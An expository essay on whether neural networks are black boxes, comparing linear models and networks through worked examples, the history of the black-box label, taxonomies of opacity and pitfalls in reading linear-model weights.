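# Are Neural Networks Black Boxes? Interpretability in Principle and in Practice

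## What can be read in a linear model and in a neural network

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the formula to examples. Some models have a handful of weights and predict rents or disease risk, while others have hundreds of billions and write text. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a model to a human in understandable terms. They want those terms to come from the field in which the model works, so an explanation of an image model would refer to objects and textures rather than pixels.

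Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and every intermediate value the network computes on any input, just as they could with a linear model. Yet linear models have a reputation for being transparent and neural networks for being black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are unavailable or not understood. Since the workings of both are available, what, if anything, makes neural networks opaque?

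### A weighted sum

A linear model multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

y = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

Suppose a model predicts monthly rent in euros as rent = 200 + 12·(floor area in square metres) + 80·(balcony), where "balcony" is 1 for flats that have one and 0 for the rest. For a flat of 50 square metres with a balcony, the prediction is 200 + 600 + 80 = 880 euros. One more square metre adds 12 euros to the prediction for every flat, whatever its size and whether or not it has a balcony.

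The usual way to find the weights is least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali (2026), in *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS*, start from this method in a tutorial that leads statisticians from regression to language models. The next step toward language models is logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through a fixed S-shaped curve to give a result between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, work through a case with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a constant of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.87, and the curve turns it into 0.70. They use the example to introduce the basic unit of a neural network, which does the same arithmetic as logistic regression.

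### A network small enough to work by hand

That unit, the neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. A network arranges neurons in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

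The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, a name that suggests more secrecy than it should. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), explains that they are called hidden because the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers before it should do.

The same chapter contains a network with two hidden neurons that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on, a function that logicians call XOR. Each input is 1 for on and 0 for off:

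h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | sum in first neuron | h1 | sum in second neuron | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On these four inputs, h1 counts the switches that are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both are on.

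No linear model can do this. Turning on the second switch has to raise the output when the first is off and lower it when the first is on, but a linear model gives the second switch a single fixed weight. In any linear model, the predictions for "both off" and "both on" add up to 2b + w1 + w2, and so do the predictions for the two mixed cases, whereas the task requires the first pair to add up to 0 and the second pair to 2. Logistic regression fails too, because its S-shaped curve keeps larger sums larger, and when two pairs have equal totals, both sums in one pair cannot be larger than both sums in the other. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest kind has this limit. A linear model fitted to the four cases by least squares predicts 0.5 for all of them.

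The two hidden neurons compute eight sums across the four inputs, and the ReLU changes only one of them. When both switches are off, it sets the second neuron's sum from −1 to 0. Without the ReLU, the network becomes (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. This linear model is correct on three inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 on the fourth. Any stack of purely linear layers collapses into one linear model in this way, so a network can do more than a linear model only because of the nonlinear step.

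### From two neurons to a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. In OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, the list has 12,288 entries. The lists then pass through alternating attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes attention as essentially a weighted sum and illustrates it with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". When computing the list for "it", the layer draws most on "chicken" and "road", because "it" could still refer to either. The network computes these proportions anew for each text; they are not stored in the file of weights. Feedforward layers then process each token separately, using the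 same calculation as the switch network on a larger scale: weighted sums, a ReLU or similar function, and weighted sums again.

Each layer adds its output to a token's list without overwriting what is there, so at any depth the list is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It does no processing itself but carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space of these lists, and rotating the surrounding weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the five-hundredth number in a list, for example, to mean anything by itself. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its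 vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next piece of text.

GPT-3 has 96 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Bilinski and colleagues count about 12 × 12,288² weights in each block. That makes 174 billion weights, and the embeddings bring the total to 175 billion. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take about 5,500 years.

### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

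People who call one model interpretable and another opaque may have different properties in mind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes four. Three are forms of transparency, which concerns how a model works, and the fourth is explanation after the fact.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The rent model takes two multiplications and two additions, the switch network perhaps a dozen steps, and both pass easily. Lipton adds that a model's size doesn't always determine the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, may be enormous, but each case follows only one path through it. The same is now true of large language models. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the full weights of a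 model online in July 2026 for anyone to download, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported. The model card of *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Even so, at one multiplication per second, a person would need some 3,300 years to work through a single token.

Decomposability requires each input, weight and step to have an intuitive meaning of its own, but it doesn't require anyone to hold the whole model in mind. The rent model qualifies because its weight of 12 means euros per square metre. It would no longer qualify if the data had anonymous columns, such as "variable 17" in place of floor area, even though the numbers in the formula would be the same. The switch network also qualifies, with some effort. Its inputs are easy to understand, and its two hidden neurons turned out to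 be a count and a test for "both". However, the weight −2 makes sense only to someone who has already worked out what those neurons do.

The two small models also differ in algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique best solution, provided there are enough examples and no input variable duplicates the others. Training a network has no such guarantee, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the result depends on the random starting values. They chose the weights of the switch network by hand, and they warn that training would usually not find such clean integers. It might also find a different mechanism. The network h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2 gives the same four answers, but its first neuron detects "only the first switch" and its second "only the second". If both inputs are set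 to one half, a case outside the training data, the original network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. The linear model's guarantee has limited value, however, because on the switch task it only ensures that training always reaches the useless answer 0.5.

Post hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to give useful information about an output the model has already produced, without trying to describe the mechanism. Lipton's examples in the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, include explanations in words, similar past cases, and maps of the inputs to which an output is most sensitive. For the rent model, the obvious explanation of 880 euros is the breakdown into 200, 600 and 80, which is also the model's own calculation. The switch network shows that an explanation can differ from the model's calculation. With both switches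 on, a slight increase in either input lowers the output, so a sensitivity map would mark both inputs as counting against "exactly one". With both inputs at 0.2, a slight increase in either raises the output. Both statements are true for those inputs, but neither gives the rule. Lipton observes that people offer only this kind of explanation, since they give reasons for their decisions but the workings of their brains have none of the three forms of transparency.

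The tiny network lacks only algorithmic transparency. A linear model can lose simulatability by growing too large and decomposability by relying on obscure inputs, so Lipton denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks.

### Reading and understanding

The switch network can be stored in a file as nine numbers: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. Anyone can read them, but the rule they implement, "exactly one switch is on", isn't written in the file and has to be worked out. Inspectability means being able to read every weight and activation, and linear models and neural networks are both fully inspectable. Usable understanding is knowledge of a model that lets someone predict, correct or rely on its behaviour.

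Researchers disagree about how much of a model a person must be able to hold in mind for it to be interpretable. Lipton counts size against a model, at least in the strictest sense of transparency. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable even if it is overwhelming, and so is a linear model with a vast number of inputs, as long as the inputs make sense. Their view seems stronger if the goal is usable understanding. A programmer can fix a fault in one part of Linux without simulating the rest, and a clerk could work through the switch network's arithmetic, get every answer right and never notice the rule.

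But Linux source code has names, comments and a division into parts that its programmers chose so that other people could follow it. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights of a language model to a compiled program, the form of software that a computer runs. Every instruction in a compiled program can be read, but a programmer who wants a human-readable version has to reconstruct it. The comparison makes neural networks seem slightly easier to understand than they are, because somebody wrote and understood the source code of the compiled program, while no such source ever existed for the hidden layers of a trained network.

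## How neural networks came to be called black boxes

The phrase "black box" originally described equipment that nobody could open. The historian Peter Galison traces its popularity to radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, where engineers kept amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. In the 1950s and 1960s the idea passed from electronic engineers to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as Petrick describes in *Building the Black Box*.

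### The sealed box

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the problem of the black box. An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals for input and output and has to work out what he can about its contents. He can only try inputs and record what happens. The problem had once come up in practice, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby also imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. It hums at 240 cycles per second, a switch marked K raises the note to 480, and a button marked "!" heats the box by 20 degrees. Such a record contains everything the engineer can learn about the box, but it doesn't settle how the box works. In support, Ashby cites a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory,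 that indefinitely many networks of relays can produce any given behaviour.

The two switch networks described earlier illustrate Shannon's result. As long as the switches are either on or off, no series of tests can distinguish them, but inspecting their weights can. A neural network on its owner's computer is therefore not a black box in the engineers' sense.

Ashby applied the term much more broadly. He argued that even a bicycle is a black box, because the links between pedal and wheel are ultimately forces between atoms, which nobody sees. A child learns to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels. If everything is a black box in this sense, the label can't distinguish neural networks from linear models.

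His remarks on very large systems are more useful here. In principle, Newton's theory determines how a cluster of 20,000 stars will move, but the full answer would fill volumes of numerical tables. An astronomer given these tables would realise that he had wanted to know something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread into a disc. The difficulty comes from the amount of detail and the choice of question, since nothing about the stars is hidden. Someone who has a language model's weights is in much the same position.

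### Looking inside, 1986 to 1997

Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with hidden layers, requires access to a network's internals. It starts from the error in the network's output and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the method in four pages and used part of that space to show what the networks had learned internally.

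One of these networks detects whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, and the resulting weights are almost as tidy as those of the hand-made switch network. Each of the two hidden neurons gives inputs at mirrored positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row add up to zero. The sizes are about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, close to a ratio of 1:2:4. Each of the eight possible patterns in one half of the row therefore has a different sum, which only its mirror image in the other half can cancel.

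The better-known example is a network that Hinton (1986) describes at greater length in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. He invented two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Together they contain 104 facts, such as that Victoria is Colin's mother. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to produce the other person. Each person has a separate input, so nothing in the input indicates a person's nationality, age or branch of the family.

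Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and examined the weights from the 24 people to the first six hidden neurons. One neuron separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the three generations, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None encoded a person's sex. Hinton thought this was probably because relationship words such as "aunt" already fix the sex of the answer. The network got all four of the remaining facts right after one training run and three of them right after another.

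Several things helped Hinton understand the neurons. He shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that useless weights would fade and the rest would be easier to interpret. He also trained the network for 1,500 passes, although a network without this shrinking needed only 573 to learn the examples. Since he had drawn the family trees himself, he knew which properties to look for. Even so, the two papers give interpretations for only three of the six neurons.

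Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg looked for patterns across neurons in NETtalk (1987), a network that learned to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time through 203 inputs and had 80 hidden neurons. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, they averaged each hidden neuron's activation, then grouped the pairings with the most similar averages. This separated vowels from consonants. When they repeated the analysis on networks that had started from different random weights, the final weights were completely different but the groups were largely the same. Paul Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) studied a network that distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. It classified up to 90.4% of 104 new echoes correctly, and they related its hidden neurons to specific features of the signal.

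In the 1990s, researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1993) grouped a neuron's incoming weights by size, replaced each group with its average, dropped groups that made no difference and wrote the rest as rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". TREPAN, a method that Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, treated the network as a black box even though its weights were available. It ran the network on as many inputs as it needed and built a decision tree that imitated the outputs.

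By 1997 the reproach was common enough for José Manuel Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena to call a paper *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* They answered no, and offered a proof. A network with one hidden layer of S-shaped neurons, they showed, is exactly equivalent to a set of rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "x is large" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The proof relies on a new way of combining two degrees of truth, a and b:

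a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the S-shaped curve has height a at x and height b at y, then a ∗ b is its height at x + y. A neuron's weighted sum can therefore be rewritten as separate conditions, one for each input, joined by ∗. Two conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 combine to 0.94, and a condition that holds to degree 0.5 leaves the result unchanged.

The translation is exact but no shorter than the network. Each output has one rule per hidden neuron, and each rule has a condition for every input. A network with NETtalk's inputs and hidden layer would yield 80 rules of 203 conditions each for a single output, which few readers would find more informative than the weights.

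### The pneumonia models

In the 1990s, American researchers tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. In *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997), Gregory Cooper and colleagues fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The project became famous in 2015, when Rich Caruana, who had trained neural networks for it, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

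They reported that the networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. On another dataset, the network's lead was about 0.02.

Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read, and one of them assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did die less often than others in the records, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used the rule to decide who could go home would have withheld that care from patients who needed it.

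The researchers assumed that a network trained on the same records had learned the same pattern. Logistic regression had learned it too, as a negative weight on asthma that they could set to zero or make positive. They could probably have found a way to correct the network as well. But Caruana and colleagues write that the team judged the network too risky for real patients, and chose logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell which other patterns of this kind the network contained.

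Cooper and colleagues' own comparison suggests that choosing the safer model sacrificed less accuracy than is usually claimed. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, and counted how many of those had died. Whether they selected 10% or 60% of the patients, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The asthma rule stood out only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. They could have overlooked a similar error about an obscure blood value, even if it was visible in the logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues used the story to argue for additive models, which show the effect of each input as a separate, readable curve.

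### Nature as the black box

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, used the phrase differently in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). His black box was nature, which takes in input variables and produces an outcome such as survival. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume the box contains a simple mechanism, such as linear or logistic regression, and then read its weights as facts about the world. A small minority treat the contents as unknown and look for any formula, including a neural network, that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the minority. He granted that the most accurate formulas are seldom simple, but objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's.

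The asthma weight fits his objection because it was readable as part of the model but badly misleading about the disease. A person can therefore understand a model and still misunderstand what it represents. The simple contrast between readable regressions and black-box networks leaves out this possibility.

The contrast between opaque neural networks and interpretable models spread anyway. In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Zachary Lipton reported that a Google search for "neural network black box" returned 2.41 million results. "Logistic regression black box" returned 600,000, and most of those pages mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, put the complaint more precisely in his essay *Deep Learning* (2018). Programmers can give a variable a name such as "last_character_typed",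 but developers can identify the parts of a network only by their "geography", such as the layer number and the position within the layer. Some people distrusted the label. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) traces its use in the humanities directly to cybernetics, and suggests that researchers who develop explanation methods have an interest in keeping the idea alive.

### Kinds of opacity

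Philosophers and social scientists usually speak of opacity, and they have divided it in several ways. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Publication removes the first, and education can remove the second. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. According to Cynthia Rudin, whom Doboszewski and Elder cite, its documentation indicates that complexity isn't the problem. The source of opacity matters in public debate because the black box metaphor does "double duty" there, as *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) puts it, as both a diagnosis of ignorance and a political complaint about missing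 scrutiny. Publishing COMPAS would do much to answer that complaint. Kimi K3 is still a black box even though anyone may download its weights, because nobody can follow them.

Paul Humphreys had already defined opacity for computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is thus a relation between a system and someone who studies it. Ashby had made a similar observation about memory. Someone who sees every part of a machine can predict its behavior from its present state, while someone who can't see one of the parts has to predict it from earlier events and will insist that the machine remembers them.

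Whether a network is opaque depends largely on which elements bear on the result. If every multiplication does, Kimi K3 is essentially opaque to human beings, but so is a linear model with enough inputs. If knowing the rule that the numbers implement is enough, a network may stop being opaque once someone finds that rule.

Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran it on particular data. For the switch network, the first is "exactly one switch is on", the second is the count and the correction for "both", and the third is a record of one run. Engineers can record a run of a large network in full, but they lack functional and structural transparency.

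Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes deep networks as mathematically "fully transparent" but "largely semantically unintelligible." In general, nobody can say what the parts of a network's formula stand for in the world, whereas the variables of an ordinary linear regression stand for things people have observed.

Duede adds that this opacity need not matter. Mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three inputs its predictions were most sensitive to and used them to formulate a conjecture, which they refined and proved by ordinary means. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody understood how the network worked.

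In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argued that scientific understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's complexity. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help people understand the disease because dermatologists have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is malignant. A network that guesses sexual orientation from faces lacks such support. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), Wetzel, Ha and colleagues likewise count a missing link between a model's parts and the real world as one form of opacity, and treat complexity as possibly a separate issue.

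The pneumonia case supports Sullivan, since the weight was easy to read and the link was missing. But finding the link sometimes requires looking inside the model. In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues noticed that their skin-cancer network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, which dermatologists tend to place next to lesions that worry them. Good background knowledge about skin did not rule this out.

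All these distinctions concern a finished model. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call the opacity of a finished model prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. Designers can record every step of training and still not understand why it went as it did. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature and give three reasons for learning opacity. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the path of training depends on the data. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible.

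When a linear model has a unique best solution, the starting point does not affect the result. Results from NETtalk suggest that, in a neural network, the starting point's effect may depend on the level of detail examined. Different starting weights led to different final weights, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg still found largely the same groups of sounds.

### The "white box" reply

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called neural networks white boxes in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), an essay against the view that advanced AI is likely to escape human control. In computer security, a white box is a system whose internals a tester can read and manipulate. Belrose and Pope argued that neural networks fit this definition because people can record every activation, change every weight and rerun the network as often as they like. Backpropagation uses this access to adjust each weight towards the behaviour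 the trainers want. Belrose and Pope considered brains the real black boxes, since nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

Access to every weight in a neural network is very useful, but the usual objection is that it doesn't amount to understanding the network. The pneumonia network illustrates the difference. The researchers could have cut the connections from the asthma input or retrained the network on altered records, and either step might have fixed the fault they knew about. But having every weight did not reveal the faults they didn't know about. More backpropagation would not have helped either, because it reduces errors on the training examples, and the hospital records did show a low death rate among asthma patients, so training rewarded the network for learning that pattern.

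Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had used "white box" more strictly in 1961, for a system built to a known plan. The hand-made switch network meets that standard. A trained network meets it only in part, because people plan its layers and training procedure but not the values of its weights. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes a three-step scale from the philosopher Hanson, in which a theory starts as a black box, becomes a grey box when some of its structure is discernible, and ends as a glass box. Hinton's family-tree network, with three of its six neurons explained, was a grey box in 1986. Researchers still dispute how far large language models have moved along this scale, most recently over a 2026 claim that the models' neurons were readable all along.

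## How far a linear model can be understood

People consider linear models transparent because each weight can be read as the change in the output when one input increases by one unit and the others stay the same. In the rent model, for example, one more square metre adds 12 euros to the predicted rent. In logistic regression, a weight is instead the change in the log odds, so a weight of 0.7 means that one more unit of the input roughly doubles the odds of the outcome.

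### Formulas, trees and curves

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz examined how well such a formula lets a person understand how a finished model's output depends on its inputs. He set aside how training found the weights and whether the model represents the world accurately. Linear models do well by this measure because the contributions of their inputs add up, so a reader can study one input at a time. The same change in an input also has the same effect whatever the inputs' starting values, which is true only of linear models. Someone who has tested a change on one flat therefore knows its effect for every flat.

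Unlike a linear model, a decision tree doesn't give each extra square metre a fixed effect on the rent. A tree might split flats by whether they are larger than 60 square metres, then by whether they have a balcony, and predict one rent for each group. An extra square metre usually changes nothing, but at the threshold it may change the predicted rent by hundreds of euros. Readers understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its splits divide the flats. This works only for small trees, since a tree that keeps growing can match any finite dataset, however complicated.

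Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain why linear models and small decision trees are both easy to understand, but he didn't find one. A small tree need not be linear, smooth, continuous or even steadily rising, and the only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a model that predicts the same rent for every flat. He concluded that a simple formula and a simple division into cases make a model understandable in different ways.

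Additive models extend the first route. They keep the sum but replace each weight with a curve:

y = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

The effect of floor area can now level off in large flats, and a reader can still see all of it in one graph. Another method that Räz discusses, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), also lets the effect of one input depend on another. It builds its formula from the same bent lines as the ReLU in a neural network and multiplies some of them together. A reader can still sort the terms by number of inputs and plot those with one or two, so bent lines alone don't make a model opaque.

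Räz uses these cases to identify four things that make a model harder to understand: many inputs, a large formula, strongly curved effects of single inputs, and complicated interactions between inputs. Deep networks usually have all four. He doesn't combine them into one score, because they trade off against each other. For example, a small tree may contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow.

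### Weights that mislead

Most people who read weights want to learn about rents or diseases as well as about the formula. Suppose the rent data contain floor area twice, once from the landlord (x1) and once from the land registry (x2), and the two columns always agree. The following formulas then give identical predictions:

12·x1

6·x1 + 6·x2

112·x1 − 100·x2

In the simplest case, where the target equals x1 and x2 = x1, the weights a and 1 − a fit perfectly for any value of a, so the data can't determine a. A reader who is given the last of the three rent formulas might conclude that a larger registered area lowers the rent. The weight can't be read in this usual way, because no flat in the data shows what happens when x2 changes and x1 doesn't. For a new flat with 50 square metres in one column and 51 in the other, the formulas contribute 600, 606 and 500 euros to the predicted rent.

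Inputs often overlap, though they are rarely exact duplicates. Lipton, writing for KDnuggets, considers a model that diagnoses diabetes. We would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight and exercise a negative one, but weight will shift from both to blood glucose, a much better predictor, if the data include it. An input that should count in favour of the diagnosis may even end up with a negative weight.

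*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes age. Suppose vaccination lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points, from 20% to 15% among 1,000 old people and from 6% to 1% among 1,000 young people, and that 800 of the old and 200 of the young get vaccinated. Then 12.2% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 8.8% of the unvaccinated. A linear model without age gives vaccination a weight of plus 3.4 points, and a model with age gives it minus 5. Both weights are calculated correctly. They differ because a weight describes how the prediction changes when the model's other inputs stay fixed, and only the second model has age among those inputs.

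Even a model with the right inputs can have a large weight on something unrelated to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two channels of a brain recording. One contains the signal that researchers want, mixed with interference from the heartbeat. The other contains only the heartbeat:

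x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best linear model is x1 − x2, with weights 1 and −1, because the subtraction removes the noise. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat adds 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and the difference is 1. The second channel on its own is useless for predicting the signal, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

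Its weight can be larger still. In another example from the same paper, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that researchers want to detect, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is practically nothing. The best weighted sum of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel *twice* the weight of the first. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a formula that accounts for this. If only x1 contains the signal, and the noise in the two channels has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best weights satisfy

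w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

The right-hand side depends only on the noise. In the example, the covariance of the noise in the two channels (c · s1 · s2) is −0.30 and the variance of the noise in the second channel (s2²) is 0.15, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2. The size of the second weight is therefore no evidence of how the second channel is related to the target.

Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could damage the wrong part of the brain. They point out that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the heartbeat example, the output is the signal, which varies with the first channel but not the second, so the second channel gets zero. Brain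 researchers still use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a 400-by-400 grid of brain connections.

The correction requires data as well as weights. Wilming and colleagues worked out how a range of explanation methods would treat a suppressor, and found that most would assign it some importance. The ones that gave it zero all used the correlations in the training data. So even for a linear model with two inputs, you can't tell from the model alone which input is related to the target.

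One can object to calling this a failure. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target, but the model does depend on the second channel, and shuffling that channel's values makes its predictions worse. In Räz's terms, a reader who sees "x1 − x2" understands the model perfectly and goes wrong only in using it to understand the brain. The distinction is sound, as the asthma weight showed. But people often choose a linear model because they hope to learn about the world from its weights, and they can't do that without further evidence.

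### Large models and obscure inputs

A sum of thousands of terms is hard to take in even if each term is clear. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an additive model with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Instead of presenting the whole model, the paper shows the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted probability was 93%, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 and in the last 3. Together they added 1.11 to the log odds, which triples the odds. A stay last month counts towards all four terms, so although the total is probably meaningful, its division into 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 may be partly arbitrary, as with the duplicated floor area.

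A short list of the terms that contribute most may also fail to describe the prediction at all if the evidence is spread thinly over a million inputs. Lipton raises this problem in connection with genetic data.

Preprocessing can also make a linear model's inputs hard to interpret. To classify documents, analysts often multiply a word's frequency in a document by a factor that is larger for words found in few other documents. Or they condense a thousand columns into fifty mixtures, each combining all the original columns. A weight of 2 on mixture 17 is then easy to read but uninformative, because the mixture has no clear meaning. Networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, so Lipton suggests that the choice may be between simple models with uninterpretable inputs and uninterpretable models with simple inputs. He cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models could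 approach a network's accuracy only with heavily hand-engineered inputs.

This is the main support for Lipton's claim that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. A compact network can be easier to understand than a linear model with a million inputs, and because the claim says "strictly", that one case is enough to prove it. But Räz replies that more inputs make *every* kind of model harder to understand. If a network and a linear model have the same inputs, the linear model still has no interactions and no curved effects. Lipton's comparison is fair when the linear model needs engineered inputs to perform as well as the network, but much weaker when it doesn't.

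### Labels

The words "floor area" beside the weight of 12 play no part in the calculation. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, based an argument on this kind of observation in his 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram used to teach causal reasoning. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics would be the same if each label were a random string, or if the diagram described how room temperature and exercise affect sleep, even though the diagram looks easy to understand. Wentworth saw interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. A node labelled "tree" is no easier to check against real trees than an unlabelled neuron is. He considered the lack of labels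 in neural networks an advantage, because it makes people's ignorance obvious.

Several commenters agreed with the point but thought the title went too far. One gave the example of a problem that takes 5 unlabelled numbers in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a network, where the probabilistic model is clearly easier to understand. If the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model would be understandable and the difference would hardly matter. On this view, the two models differ in degree, though the difference may be large.

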